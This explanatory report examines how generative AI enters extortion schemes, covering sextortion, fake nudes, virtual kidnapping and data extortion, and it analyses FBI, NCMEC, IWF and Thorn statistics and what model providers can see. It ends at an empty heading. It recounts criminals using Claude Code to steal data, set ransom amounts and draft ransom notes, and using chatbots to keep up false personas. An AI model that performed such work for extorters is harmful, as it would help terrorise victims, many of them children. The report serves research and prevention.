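# Generative AI in extortion schemes and what model providers can detect

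## How an extortion scheme works and where generative AI enters it

Extortion is the crime of demanding money, images or acts from someone by threatening harm, which can be violence, arrest or the exposure of something private. Leverage is whatever the extorter uses to make the threat, such as an intimate photograph, a company's stolen files or a relative supposedly held hostage. It can be real or invented. Generative AI (software that produces text, pictures, speech or video on request) matters to the crime because it can help invent leverage and write the messages that extortion relies on.

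Fraud is a different crime from extortion, though the same people often commit both. A fraudster deceives victims about what they are paying for, as when someone hoping for a return puts savings into a trading platform that does not exist. An extortion victim knows what the money is for and pays out of fear, as when someone pays a stranger not to send nude pictures to their classmates.

Extortion and deception overlap when the threat is false. A caller who claims to have kidnapped a girl and demands a ransom while she is at school is both deceiving and threatening her parents. Such cases belong with extortion because the threat makes the parents pay.

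The FBI classifies extortion a little differently in its statistics. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the yearly tally from its online-crime reporting centre, defines extortion as the "unlawful extraction of money or property through intimidation or undue exercise of authority". Analysts give each complaint a single crime type, and there are separate types for impersonating an official to collect or extort money and for ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer until the owner pays. A demand from a fake policeman can therefore fall outside the FBI's extortion figures.

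### The main kinds

Sextortion is extortion by threatening to share sexual images. In financial sextortion, the extorter wants money. According to FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crimes bureau, the extorter usually uses a false persona to persuade the victim to send explicit pictures, then threatens to send them to friends and family unless the victim pays. Victims can be any age, but boys between 14 and 17 are especially vulnerable.

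Some online groups use extortion to get obedience more than money. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes The Com, a set of communities made up largely of children aged 8 to 17. Members shower a vulnerable child with affection, obtain secrets or compromising images, and use them to force the child to make more sexual material or commit violence on camera, including against themselves. Europol lists sexual gratification, status, belonging and a desire to spread fear among the motives.

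In virtual kidnapping, the extorter demands a ransom for someone who has not been abducted. The FBI warned in *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) that some extorters send an altered photograph as proof of life. Other extorters pose as police and exploit the victim's fear of arrest. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a Cambodia-based network in which some members posed as police and told people to pay fines for serious crimes, while others ran romance and investment frauds.

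Data extortion means stealing an organisation's data and demanding payment not to publish it. It grew out of ransomware. Early gangs locked victims' files and charged to unlock them, but companies have become better at recovering lost data, and Europol finds many of them more willing to pay to keep files from leaking. Anthropic reported in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft group, had used its Claude models in operations that ended in pay-or-leak demands.

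### The stages, and what a machine can take over

Samuel and Samson Ogoshi, two brothers in Lagos, ran a sextortion scheme that targeted more than 100 people, at least 11 of them minors. A 17-year-old died because of it in March 2022, and in September 2024 a US court sentenced each brother to 210 months in prison. FinCEN describes the case in some detail without mentioning AI, and the death came months before ChatGPT's release. The case is therefore a decent baseline for judging what generative tools add to a method that already worked.

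**Choosing a target.** The brothers looked up where their victims lived, studied and worked, and who their friends and relatives were. A language model could do much of that reading and pick out details from a profile, such as a hobby worth mentioning or the name of a school, but it cannot supply facts that nobody has posted or leaked. Criminals can also select targets in bulk. Europol reports that fraud centres use voice chatbots to screen people before a human operator takes over. It describes this only for fraud, but extorters could use the same technique.

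**Making contact.** The Ogoshis bought hacked social media accounts and posed as young women. According to FinCEN, extorters generally pose as an attractive person of the opposite sex and about the target's age, then suggest moving to a private messaging app. Generative tools replace the most labour at this stage, because the work consists of writing, translating and keeping up a character. OpenAI found that the Cambodian network used ChatGPT for all three. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a separate case, in which a fake dating agency aimed at young men in Indonesia combined staff typing prompts by hand with an automated chatbot. These cases were mostly fraud, but financial sextortion starts in much the same way, so the evidence applies to it reasonably well.

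An extorter who uses a chatbot still needs online accounts, and those require phone numbers. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who rented out numbers from some 40,000 SIM cards. Europol says criminals used the service to set up more than 49 million online accounts, and that the crimes that followed included extortion. Many extorters also need no false persona. In a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), a report by the child-safety group Thorn, 36 per cent of those who had suffered sextortion as minors knew the extorter in person.

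**Obtaining leverage.** Extorters can get compromising images without AI by asking victims for them or taking them without consent. Of the 285 sextortion victims in Thorn's survey, 44 per cent said the extorter had recorded or screenshotted them without consent, and 23 per cent said the extorter had passed off a picture of somebody else as theirs. Only 13 per cent, or about 37 people, reported a fake nude made with AI. These figures are rough because respondents could give several answers and teenage victims may not know how a picture was made. Even so, bluffing with a false picture was evidently common without AI.

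Generative AI lets an extorter fabricate a nude image of someone who refuses to send one. Previously, an extorter who was refused could only bluff. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the national reporting system for child sexual exploitation. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* describes cases in which a child refused to send a nude and the offender generated one to blackmail the child. FinCEN, citing law enforcement, reports the same pattern.

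The limits on fabrication depend on the type of extortion. A fake image requires a photo of the victim, and a cloned voice requires a recording. Targets can also check some claims. Parents can call a daughter who has supposedly been kidnapped, and a company can compare a supposed leak with its own records. A fake nude is harder to counter because classmates who receive it may believe it even though the victim knows it is fake. Data extortion usually requires real data, so AI is used to help steal it rather than fabricate it.

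**Making the threat and the demand.** Threats can come very quickly. Among victims in Thorn's survey who had knowingly shared an image with someone they knew only online, 29 per cent received a threat within a day, compared with 7 per cent of those who had shared one with someone they knew offline. The two groups were small, at 56 and 65 people. The FBI notes that a sextorter's first message may be a threat, with a claim to have pictures already. In Thorn's sample, 39 per cent of victims faced a demand for more sexual images, 22 per cent a demand for money and 9 per cent a demand to hurt themselves.

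A model can write the threat in good English, or any other language, and help set the ransom. The clearest case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into organisations, steal their data and extort them. The Japan Times (2025) reported at least 17 victims in a month and demands from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic, quoted in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), says Claude "analyzed the exfiltrated financial data to determine appropriate ransom amounts" and produced the ransom notes.

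Criminals were already willing to pay for that work, which a general-purpose model can now do. In August 2025 the ransomware group DragonForce announced a service that would analyse a victim's stolen data and prepare call scripts and letters, for a fee that could exceed 20 per cent of the ransom, according to Europol. Europol does not say whether DragonForce uses AI for this.

No model can give an extorter the means to carry out a threat. To send a picture to someone's family, the extorter must know who the family are and how to reach them. But extorters often manage without carrying out the threat. Only 17 per cent of victims in Thorn's survey knew of a threat their extorter had fulfilled. The share was 33 per cent among victims who knew the extorter offline and 8 per cent among those who did not.

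**Collecting payment.** AI matters least at this stage. Children rarely have much money, so extorters haggle to find out what they can raise. Minors typically pay $10 to $50 at a time and adults $500 to $2,500, according to FinCEN. A chatbot could do the haggling, but extorters still need accounts to receive the money. Those abroad often use money mules, who receive payments in their own accounts and pass them on, typically for a 20 per cent cut. In one Delaware case, US prosecutors allege that a group tried to extort about $6.9 million from thousands of people and took about $1.9 million through payment apps alone. The alleged scheme required people to collect cash, deposit it and send it to Côte d'Ivoire.

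**Repeat demands.** Extorters tend to ask again once a victim has paid, and both FinCEN and Europol describe demands that continue after the victim has complied. AI-generated images probably make this worse. An extorter's promise to delete a real photograph was never reliable, and a promise to delete a fake is less so, because anyone with the original snapshot can make another. Victims may also be defrauded by people who pose as lawyers, police or recovery experts and charge high fees to retrieve the images.

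### Who sees what

Four terms help explain who could notice any of this. A model provider is a company that runs a generative model on its own computers and sells or gives access to it, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT or Anthropic with Claude. Other companies' software reaches the model through an API, a channel for sending requests and receiving replies, so a person using a translation or photo app may be using a provider's model without knowing it. A classifier is a program that automatically scores a request, reply or file for a particular kind of misuse, and providers run classifiers on their traffic. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, and its maker can't see what people do with the downloaded copies. Europol says offenders often produce synthetic child abuse images on offline models, and in those cases the first row of the table below is empty.

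| Party | What it can usually see | What it seldom sees |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, uploaded files and the model's output: a persona, a translation, a draft note, an edited photo | Whether anyone sent the result, to whom, and whether the victim paid |
| App built on the model | Its own users' accounts and what they ask for | What a user does with a file after saving it |
| Messaging platform | Accounts, contacts and victims' reports; the messages too, unless end-to-end encryption hides them | How the extorter made the words or images |
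| Payment service | Sender, recipient, amount, timing and any memo | The threat behind the payment |
| Police | What a victim saved and reported, and records that companies still hold | Encrypted chats, deleted records and cases nobody reports |

A provider may have the script or the picture and still miss the extortion, since the threat is usually sent through another company's service. In Thorn's survey, 60 per cent of victims who received threats through technology got them on social media and 56 per cent through messaging services. The Cambodian case shows how little a provider can learn about the outcome, even after a full investigation. OpenAI began investigating because of a lead from WhatsApp. It could read the personas, the translated messages and the forged legal notices, and it estimated from the scammers' conversations that they had dealt with hundreds of targets, but it could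 not verify what any of those targets had lost.

An API request carries a key, in effect a password that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic found criminals running their attacks with keys stolen from legitimate customers. To the provider, such traffic appears to come from the customer whose key was stolen.

Payment services occasionally see direct evidence of extortion when victims pay. Victims have typed pleas such as "please stop" into the memo line of a transfer. FinCEN lists such pleas as a warning sign for banks, but adds that extorters increasingly tell victims to write an innocent-sounding memo.

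Police could in principle join these fragments, but they depend on records that others hold, and Europol says the data is often gone by the time investigators ask for it. They also depend on someone coming forward, and one in seven of the victims Thorn surveyed had told no one.

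## How much extortion involves AI

No public body counts extortion cases by whether the extorter used AI. Police, charities and survey researchers publish related figures, each with gaps. About 2 per cent of the extortion complaints the FBI received in 2025 mention AI. Thorn's figure of 13 per cent covers only AI-made nudes reported by young victims of sextortion. The largest published figure, NCMEC's 1.5 million "generative AI" reports for 2025, does not measure extortion, and most of those reports concern something other than AI-made images.

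### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's online-crime centre, which takes complaints from victims of any age, received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025. Of these, 22,364 (about 2 per cent) mentioned AI, with reported losses of $893 million. Among the 89,129 extortion complaints, 1,764 (also about 2 per cent) mentioned AI. Losses in those cases came to $2.9 million, out of $122.5 million for all extortion.

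Extortion therefore accounts for hardly any of the $893 million. Investment fraud makes up $632 million, and 6 per cent of investment complaints mention AI, three times the share for extortion. Part of the difference in AI mentions may be that investment fraudsters often show their targets a faked video of a celebrity or chief executive, whereas many extortion victims see only a message and perhaps a photograph.

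The FBI labels a complaint "AI related" when the information in it refers to AI, and does not claim to have established how the criminal worked. The count can therefore include cases where a victim wrongly suspects that a picture made with ordinary editing software is AI-made. It also misses cases where the extorter wrote the messages with a chatbot and the victim never noticed.

The table's 26 crime types also account for only 13,496 of the 22,364 AI complaints, so 8,868 have no listed crime. (The FBI's main table has a similar gap, with listed types adding up to about 768,000 of the million complaints.) If all 8,868 were extortion, which is very unlikely, AI's share of extortion complaints would be about 11 per cent. The FBI's confidence and romance fraud category includes calls in which a criminal mimics a relative in distress. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to these calls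 in 2025, and any that involved a ransom demand would be missing from the extortion row.

The FBI did not publish a count of extortion complaints involving AI for earlier years, so there is no trend to report. Total extortion complaints jumped from 48,223 in 2023 to 86,415 in 2024, then rose only 3 per cent in 2025, while reported losses fell by about 14 per cent. Generative tools improved a great deal during 2025, but if they were causing a surge in extortion, it had not reached the FBI's complaint totals by the end of that year. This is weak evidence against the more dramatic accounts, since many victims never complain.

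The figures are nearly useless for measuring how much data extortion involves AI. Only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints mention AI, but a company that finds its files stolen can rarely tell what software helped the thief. Anthropic knew that Claude had helped with the extortion campaign described earlier because it could see how the criminal used Claude. The FBI also says its ransomware figures leave out attacks that organisations report directly to its field offices.

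Sextortion is the largest, or nearly the largest, part of the FBI's extortion caseload. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion submissions in 2025, and adults sent most of those that gave an age. People in their twenties sent 22,061, and people under 20 sent 11,316. The FBI does not publish how many sextortion submissions mention AI. The nearest figure covers all crimes against children, where 214 of 7,239 complaints (3 per cent) mention AI.

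### Financial sextortion reports to NCMEC

NCMEC's figures cover only children, and most of its reports come from companies. It received more than 50,000 reports of financial sextortion in 2025, or about 137 a day, up from more than 36,000 in 2024 (NCMEC, 2026). NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists more than 80,000 reports of sextortion of all kinds, including demands for more images. Adding these figures to the FBI's would count some cases twice, because the FBI passed more than 5,700 submissions involving minors on to NCMEC.

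The rise is hard to interpret because the reporting rules changed. In 2024 the US Congress passed the REPORT Act, which requires online platforms to report child sex trafficking and the enticement of children, the category that includes sextortion, as well as abuse images. Reports of enticement rose 158 per cent in a year and reports of trafficking rose 323 per cent. NCMEC attributes much of the trafficking increase to the new requirement, which exposed crimes that platforms had not previously had to report. Reports of financial sextortion rose by only 37 per cent, so the law may have inflated that figure less, but nobody has separated the law's effect from any real increase in crime.

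Just over 300 companies filed CyberTipline reports in 2025, and five of them filed more than three-quarters of the total. NCMEC says that offenders now move conversations to private and encrypted apps more quickly, and that some encrypted platforms report little or nothing to it. Reports from the public help fill this gap. Among public sextortion reports where NCMEC knows the reporter's relationship to the victim, 94 per cent come from the child or a parent.

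NCMEC has not published how many of the 50,000 cases involved a fabricated image. That would be hard to count from company reports alone, because platforms usually cannot tell whether a nude picture sent by an extorter is real or was made from an ordinary photo with a nudification tool.

### The 1.5 million "generative AI" reports

NCMEC says its CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, of which more than 1.5 million had some link to generative AI. The 1.5 million figure is not a count of AI-made abuse images, and it doesn't show that AI now drives the sexual extortion of children.

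Companies report to NCMEC on a standard form, which has had a single checkbox for generative AI. According to NCMEC's technical documentation, ticking the box means the file is believed to be AI-generated. Companies have also ticked it when a user typed a request for abuse imagery, when a user uploaded a known abuse image as part of a prompt, or when the company found such an image in its training data. NCMEC can't tell these cases apart unless the company explains in the free-text box.

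In July 2025 the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, against 67,000 in the whole of 2024, under a headline about AI-generated images flooding the internet. Amazon had filed 380,000 of them. The explanation came out only in January 2026, when Bloomberg reported that Amazon had been scanning its AI training data with hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. At least 78 per cent of the half-year total therefore involved no AI-made imagery, as Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (2026), pointed out within a day or so of the Bloomberg article. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

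Many of Amazon's reports may not have concerned abuse imagery of any kind. The fingerprints used to find known abuse images change only a little when somebody resizes or recompresses a picture, so whoever runs the scan has to decide how close a match must be. A loose threshold misses fewer copies of known images but wrongly flags more innocent files. Amazon chose a loose one, and its spokesperson told Bloomberg that it "yields a high percentage of false positives". Nobody outside the company can tell how high that percentage is, because the reports included neither the files nor their fingerprints.

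Pfefferkorn, who had interviewed NCMEC staff for an earlier Stanford study of AI-made abuse imagery, largely blamed the form. She argued that NCMEC had known since at least February 2025 that companies interpreted the checkbox differently, yet it released the half-year total without a breakdown, and the misreading lasted six months. During that time, the press release for a US Senate bill cited the New York Times article as evidence that AI-generated material was proliferating. She wanted NCMEC to correct the record and redesign the form so that companies could state exactly what part AI had played.

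She criticized Amazon about as harshly. Its AI division had filed 30,759 reports in 2024, about 84 a day, and in early 2025 was sending more than 2,000 a day without clearly stating what they were. NCMEC told her that it had begun rebuilding its reporting system, which would take several years, but that a better form could not force companies to disclose more than they chose to. It also said it had learned of the false positives only the week before.

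I think NCMEC's point is fair, but it does not answer the complaint that NCMEC published a total without explaining it, when it could have included an explanation.

NCMEC did publish a breakdown two months later, in *The Work Never Stops* (2026). By then the full-year figure for Amazon's AI division had passed 1.1 million.

| What the reports describe | Reports in 2025 | AI-made imagery? |
|---|---|---|
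| Amazon's scan of AI training data | more than 1.1 million | No |
| Abuse images that others found in AI training data | more than 12,000 | Not as such |
| Users altering existing abuse files with AI tools, without a prompt | more than 145,000 | Altered images of real abuse |
| Users uploading images and typing prompts to try to generate abuse imagery | more than 30,000 | Attempts, whether or not they worked |
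| Users generating or possessing AI-made abuse imagery | more than 7,000 | Yes |
| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 | Not necessarily |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | more than 133,000 | Unknown |

The rows add up to about 1.43 million, and rounding probably explains the difference. Only the roughly 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-made imagery clearly fit the popular reading, and they make up less than 0.5 per cent of the total. NCMEC's annual report gives a broader figure of more than 182,000 reports of offenders possessing, generating or attempting to generate such material. That figure matches the sum of three rows in the table, and four-fifths of those reports involve people altering existing abuse files.

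The table has no row for extortion. If someone uploaded a classmate's photo to make a fake nude for blackmail, and the AI company detected it, the case might be counted among the 30,000 attempts or the 133,000 unexplained reports. If the extorter used an open-weight model at home, the case would reach NCMEC only if a platform or the victim reported the threat. It would then probably be counted as sextortion, whether or not the report was marked as involving AI.

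### British children's reports

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, runs Report Remove with the helpline Childline. Under-18s use the service to report sexual images of themselves that have spread or might spread. Since 2025 they have been able to indicate on the form that they believe an image is fake, so it is one of the few sources where this information comes directly from victims.

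Children suspected that the imagery was fake in 397 reports in 2025 and in 420 in the first six months of 2026, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The 2025 figure is about a fifth of the 1,894 reports that the service handled that year. IWF analysts confirmed that the imagery met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material in 221 of the 397 cases and 268 of the 420, but the claim that it was fake still rests on the child's word.

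The "faked" option also covers more than AI. It includes computer-generated imagery and any other form of image editing, such as pasting a head onto another body with old software. A report of a fake does not necessarily involve blackmail, because children also use the service when a classmate has shared a picture or when they fear that one will spread.

The IWF counts sextortion separately, and two news articles have misreported its percentage shares as growth rates. IWF's *Nine reports a week from UK children facing online 'sextortion'* (2026) gives 394 sextortion reports in 2025, or 34 per cent of the 1,175 reports that analysts confirmed, up from 23 per cent in 2024. IWF's *Children in UK report online sextortion attempts in record numbers* (2026), an article on the charity's own site, wrongly states that the number of reports rose by 34 per cent, and The Independent's *Record number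 of children reporting online sextortion in UK, data reveals* (2026) wrongly states that it rose by 23 per cent.

The real increase was much larger. The summary of the charity's annual report, IWF (2026), gives 397 sextortion cases and a rise of 127 per cent, which implies about 175 cases the year before. The three extra cases probably reached the IWF by another route, since IWF's *'On-demand premium access' to children's suffering as gangs reap profits* says that almost all the cases came through Report Remove. The number of suspected fakes is also 397, by coincidence.

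The IWF's April release puts the growth in confirmed reports of all kinds in 2025 at 83 per cent, but its annual summary puts it at 50 per cent. The lower figure fits better with the 127 per cent rise in sextortion cases, which implies about 175 cases in 2024. Growth of 50 per cent implies about 780 confirmed reports that year, and the 23 per cent that were sextortion would come to about 180. Growth of 83 per cent would imply only about 150 sextortion cases in 2024 and a rise of more than 160 per cent.

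Sextortion reports in the first half of 2026 had already passed the total for all of 2025, and 95 per cent involved boys, according to IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, released in October. Some of the growth may reflect publicity. IWF's *Think Before You Share Wins Two Major Sector Awards* credits an awareness campaign that accompanied a 77 per cent rise in young people's reports to the service, and the director of Childline welcomed the 2025 figures as a sign that more children knew where to get help.

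The published totals barely narrow down how many of the 394 sextortion cases involved a fake. All 221 confirmed reports with suspected fakes could have been sextortion cases, which would make fakes more than half of the 394, or none of them could have been. The overlap may be small, because boys made 98 per cent of the sextortion reports in 2025, whereas 97 per cent of the AI-generated abuse images that the IWF assessed that year depicted girls. This is not strong evidence, because the images that analysts find on websites may differ from the ones children report, and the IWF has not published the sex of the children who reported fakes.

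The count of AI-generated child sexual abuse images doesn't measure the number of victims, though people sometimes read it that way. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. The IWF searches for this material itself, so the number depends partly on where its analysts look, and the charity warns against treating its findings as a measure of global prevalence. One user can also make hundreds of images without threatening anybody.

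### What surveys find

Surveys reach victims who never report, so they are the best check on the official counts. In Thorn's autumn 2024 survey, 24 per cent of the young Americans questioned said somebody had threatened to share a sexual image of them while they were under 18. The rate was 20 per cent among teenagers under 18 and 31 per cent among those aged 18 to 20.

Thorn's survey a year earlier had found 6 per cent, among 1,040 children aged 9 to 17. Thorn offers three explanations for the jump: sampling error, the position of the question (late in the earlier questionnaire, near the start of the later one) and a real increase. The younger sample in the earlier survey must also account for some of it, since nine-year-olds have had less time to become victims. Thorn also cites an Australian Institute of Criminology survey in which 11 per cent of adolescents had experienced sextortion,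 and a study of more than 16,000 adults in ten countries that put the figure at roughly one in seven. Sextortion of minors is clearly common, but the estimates differ by a factor of four.

Thorn's question about threats covered images "real or fake", so the 24 per cent figure doesn't show how many threats involved AI. The 13 per cent figure comes from the follow-up question about how the extorter got the image, and is the most direct estimate available of how much sextortion uses AI-made nudes. It is based on only 285 victims, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 9 to 17 per cent. Overall, about 3 per cent of the young people surveyed had been threatened with a nude they believed to be AI-made.

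The estimate is probably too low for new cases in 2026, though nobody has measured by how much. Thorn told people who had been through sextortion more than once to describe the first time, and 84 per cent of victims had been teenagers then. A 20-year-old surveyed in 2024 could have been describing something that happened in 2018, before nudification tools were widely available. Image generators have also improved in the two years since the survey.

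Meanwhile, demands for money have become more common. Thorn's evidence for the rise of financial schemes, which mainly target teenage boys, is an analysis of CyberTipline reports that it published with NCMEC in 2024. This trend may reduce the share of extortion that involves AI, because an extorter who can persuade a boy to send a real picture has less need to make a fake one.

### Estimating AI's share

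The FBI's 2 per cent and Thorn's 13 per cent do not contradict each other. Thorn asked victims how the image had been obtained, while the FBI counts people who happened to mention AI in a complaint about any kind of extortion. The FBI's figure is sensitive to small mistakes by complainants, which a little arithmetic shows. Suppose that AI played a part in a fraction *p* of extortion cases. Let *d* be the chance that a victim of such a case notices and mentions it, and *f* the chance that a victim of ordinary extortion mentions AI anyway. Then:

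observed share = *p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

If no victim wrongly blames AI and half of the victims of AI-assisted extortion notice it, an observed share of 2 per cent means a true share of 4 per cent. If only one in ten notices, the true share is 20 per cent. If one in ten notices but one ordinary victim in a hundred wrongly blames AI, the true share falls to about 11 per cent. If one ordinary victim in fifty wrongly blames AI, mistakes alone account for the 2 per cent. These values of *d* and *f* are only illustrations, because no study has measured either, but they are all believable. The FBI's figure is therefore compatible with AI playing a part in almost no extortion cases, or in a fifth of them or more.

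Which error is more common depends on what the AI did. Victims can usually tell whether a nude photograph of themselves is real, since they know whether they ever posed for one. They can still be wrong about the method, because a picture of somebody else or a crude edit can pass for AI. A frightened teenager may also call a real picture fake out of embarrassment. Victims have almost no way to tell whether AI wrote a message, since a fluent threat might come from a chatbot, a translator or an extorter with good English. Counting complaints that mention AI must therefore miss most AI-written text, and I know of no survey that could measure how much.

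Under-reporting lowers every total, but it distorts AI's share only if victims of AI-assisted extortion report more or less often than other victims. The FBI and Thorn both note that shame keeps many victims quiet. Someone who never sent a picture has less to be ashamed of, which would make fakes over-represented in official reports. But a victim who knows the picture is fake may block the extorter and tell nobody, which would make fakes under-represented. The evidence does not show which effect is larger.

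The most defensible estimate for sexual extortion is that extorters used AI-made fake images against about one in ten young victims by 2024, and the share has probably risen since. No defensible estimate exists for extortion as a whole, including the use of AI to write threats and handle stolen data. The share could be many times the FBI's 2 per cent. Victims cannot supply the evidence needed to measure it, which would have to come from extorters' devices or from the companies whose models they use.

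## Fabricated images as leverage

Extorters used to need a real intimate picture of the victim, which they usually got by coaxing the victim into sending one. In *Traces of Abuse*, Wyss, Turk and colleagues (2026) divide this older form of sextortion into an exchange of pictures and the threat that follows. They argue that generative AI makes the exchange unnecessary, because a photo from a public profile is enough to make a fake. Refusing to send nudes to strangers used to keep people fairly safe, except from hacked accounts and hidden recordings, but it does not protect them from fabricated images.

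A fake doesn't have to be as frightening as a real picture to be worth an extorter's time. Suppose, for illustration, that one target in twenty sends a nude and two in five of those then pay. The older scheme gets money from 2 per cent of its targets. An extorter who sends everybody a fake does just as well if 2 per cent pay, and doesn't have to flirt with them first.

### What a nudification tool does

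A nudification tool turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a picture of the same person apparently naked. It keeps the face and pose from the original but generates a plausible body based on the images it was trained on, because the photo doesn't show what is under the clothes. The victim can often see where the generated body is wrong, but a classmate or an employer has nothing to compare it with.

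Faking a nude by hand took time and skill in photo editing. *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (Flynn, Powell and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with ten perpetrators in Australia, one of whom said he was surprised and rather scared by how easy making a fake had become. The tools can now make videos too. IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) mentions at least two young people who reported pornographic clips apparently generated from a fully clothed selfie.

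Fallon McNulty of NCMEC told Axios for *AI's darkest turn* that financial sextortion of a teenager once took days or even years but could now be over in hours. AI is only part of the reason, because extorters who have real pictures also make threats sooner than they used to.

Less contact also leaves police with less evidence. Wyss and colleagues point out that an extorter who exchanges fewer messages on fewer platforms has fewer chances to make a mistake. The service that made the fake may hold useful records, such as uploads or payments, but investigators can't ask for them until they have a suspect or know which service to approach. The argument rests on invented scenarios rather than case files, but the reasoning is hard to fault.

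### How extorters use fakes

The simplest schemes start with a fabricated image. McNulty described children who had never spoken to the extorter or sent anyone a picture, but who received an explicit image made from their profile photo and were told nobody would believe it wasn't them. *AI-powered 'nudify' apps fuel deadly wave of digital blackmail*, an AFP report in The Star, describes a 16-year-old boy in Kentucky who died by suicide in 2025. His parents found messages demanding $3,000 to keep an apparently AI-generated nude of him from his family and friends. Investigators were still looking into the case when AFP reported it.

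Other extorters make a fake when the target refuses to provide a real nude. In NCMEC's cases of children who had refused to send a nude, the offenders used the fake to demand real ones. A man in the Australian study refused to undress on a video call, ended the call and blocked the other person. The extorter then made a fake nude from a shirtless photo on the man's Facebook page and demanded money. When the man refused to pay, the extorter sent the picture to at least one of his friends.

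He was one of four victims in that study who described something like sextortion, and all four had first met somebody online. One of them had only had a friendly, nonsexual video call with a woman she had met on Facebook before the fakes arrived. So the first phase has not always disappeared in the way Wyss and colleagues suggest. The extorter often still makes contact and wins some trust, but the victim can no longer stop the scheme by refusing to share anything sexual.

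Offenders who can make fakes may still demand real images. Some want the sexual material for its own sake, and a real image is also better leverage because the victim can no longer truthfully deny it. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, note that extortion can mix synthetic and real pictures in this way, and that sometimes the extorter only threatens to make a fake. A woman in the Australian study had turned down a friend's romantic interest, and he told her he could produce naked pictures of her and say she had sent them.

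In February 2024 the IWF obtained a manual of more than 210 pages on extorting images from children. It recommended using nudification tools to blackmail children who refused to send nudes, and its author claimed to have succeeded with 13-year-old girls.

Some extorters add real personal details to the fake. C.A. Goldberg, a law firm that represents victims of online blackmail, describes offenders who present a fake nude together with a file on the victim's friends, relatives and workplace. They demand a real nude, use it to generate a sexual video, and then ask for money. The file matters as much as the picture because it shows that the sender can reach the people whose opinion the victim cares about, which a fake alone does not.

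### Cases that reached the police

Delhi police arrested a 30-year-old man on 4 June 2026 after a 19-year-old woman complained through India's cybercrime portal. According to the police account in IANS's *Cyber extortionist arrested for blackmailing women using AI-morphed images* (2026), he posed as a recruiter, collected young women's CVs and persuaded them to join video calls for "verification". He then allegedly used AI tools to turn screenshots of the calls into obscene images.

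The complainant received her picture on WhatsApp with a demand for 30,000 rupees (a few hundred dollars) to delete it. Her family paid. Several months later, in February 2026 according to NDTV, the blackmailer asked for more, and after haggling she sent another 10,000 rupees. He kept asking for money, and also for the contact details of other young women. She refused, the threats continued, and she went to the police.

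This is the police account, which no court has tested, but it is one of the fuller descriptions of how such a scheme runs. AI was used for one step, fabricating the images. The photographs came from the false job offer, and the CVs would have provided personal details. Police say they had arrested the same man in 2022 and 2023 in cases of extortion, sexual harassment and stalking.

Singapore Law Watch's *Scammers using deepfake nude images to demand money from victims in Singapore* reports that a young man paid $2,200 in three transfers over a realistic fake video. The extorters made new demands after he begged them to delete it. He stopped paying when he told his brother, who suggested going to the police. NCMEC advises children to get help before deciding whether to pay, since paying rarely stops the blackmail.

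Moshkovitz (2026), writing for the news site ynet, reports that Israeli prosecutors accuse a 34-year-old convicted sex offender from Nazareth of making a fake nude from a woman's social media photo and demanding 50,000 shekels. The woman went to the police and kept writing to him under the investigators' guidance, and they arrested him at the meeting arranged for the handover.

An extorter can also target many people at once. In November 2026 Israeli prosecutors charged a Tel Aviv man with threatening numerous women with sexual images and videos that he allegedly made from their Facebook and Instagram photos. According to The Jerusalem Post's *State indicts Tel Aviv man for using AI-generated sexual images for blackmail*, he used dozens of phone numbers and published the fakes in several instances. FOX 2 Detroit's *Victim of AI sextortion responds after Commerce Twp. suspect arrested* reports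 that a Michigan man faces federal charges of extorting an Oregon photographer and content creator with AI-made pornography of her.

### Faked proof of life

Fabricated pictures also serve virtual kidnappers. The FBI's December 2025 warning says that the criminals typically make contact by text message, claim to hold a relative and often threaten serious violence unless the family pays at once. They then send what looks like a genuine photo or video of the relative, which they have altered from material on social media or other public sites. Axios' *AI-generated kidnapping scams are coming, FBI warns* places this step at the moment when the family asks for proof. (Some extorters use a cloned voice for the same purpose.)

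Some extortionists send the picture as a timed message that disappears, which the FBI says limits how long the family can study it. It also leaves the family with nothing to compare against their own photos or give to the police, which is presumably why the FBI tells people to screenshot or record whatever arrives.

The errors it lists are missing tattoos or scars and inaccurate body proportions. Inaccurate proportions will probably become less common as generators improve. The IWF's analysts, who routinely review synthetic abuse images, say they no longer find irregularities in recent ones apart from minor blurring. Missing tattoos and scars will probably persist, because better software can't reproduce a mark that doesn't appear in the photos the extorter has, such as a forearm tattoo on someone who wears long sleeves in every public photo.

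The FBI mainly advises trying to reach the relative before considering payment, and it suggests agreeing on a family code word in advance. It also warns people who post about a missing relative that scammers may contact them. These families are the most vulnerable because they can't call the relative to check whether they are safe.

It is unclear how often this happens. The warning gives no number of cases and describes criminals "altering" photos without mentioning AI. Axios claims the pictures are AI-generated, which is plausible, but ordinary editing software could produce some of the same pictures with the same mistakes.

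### Whether a known fake has any power

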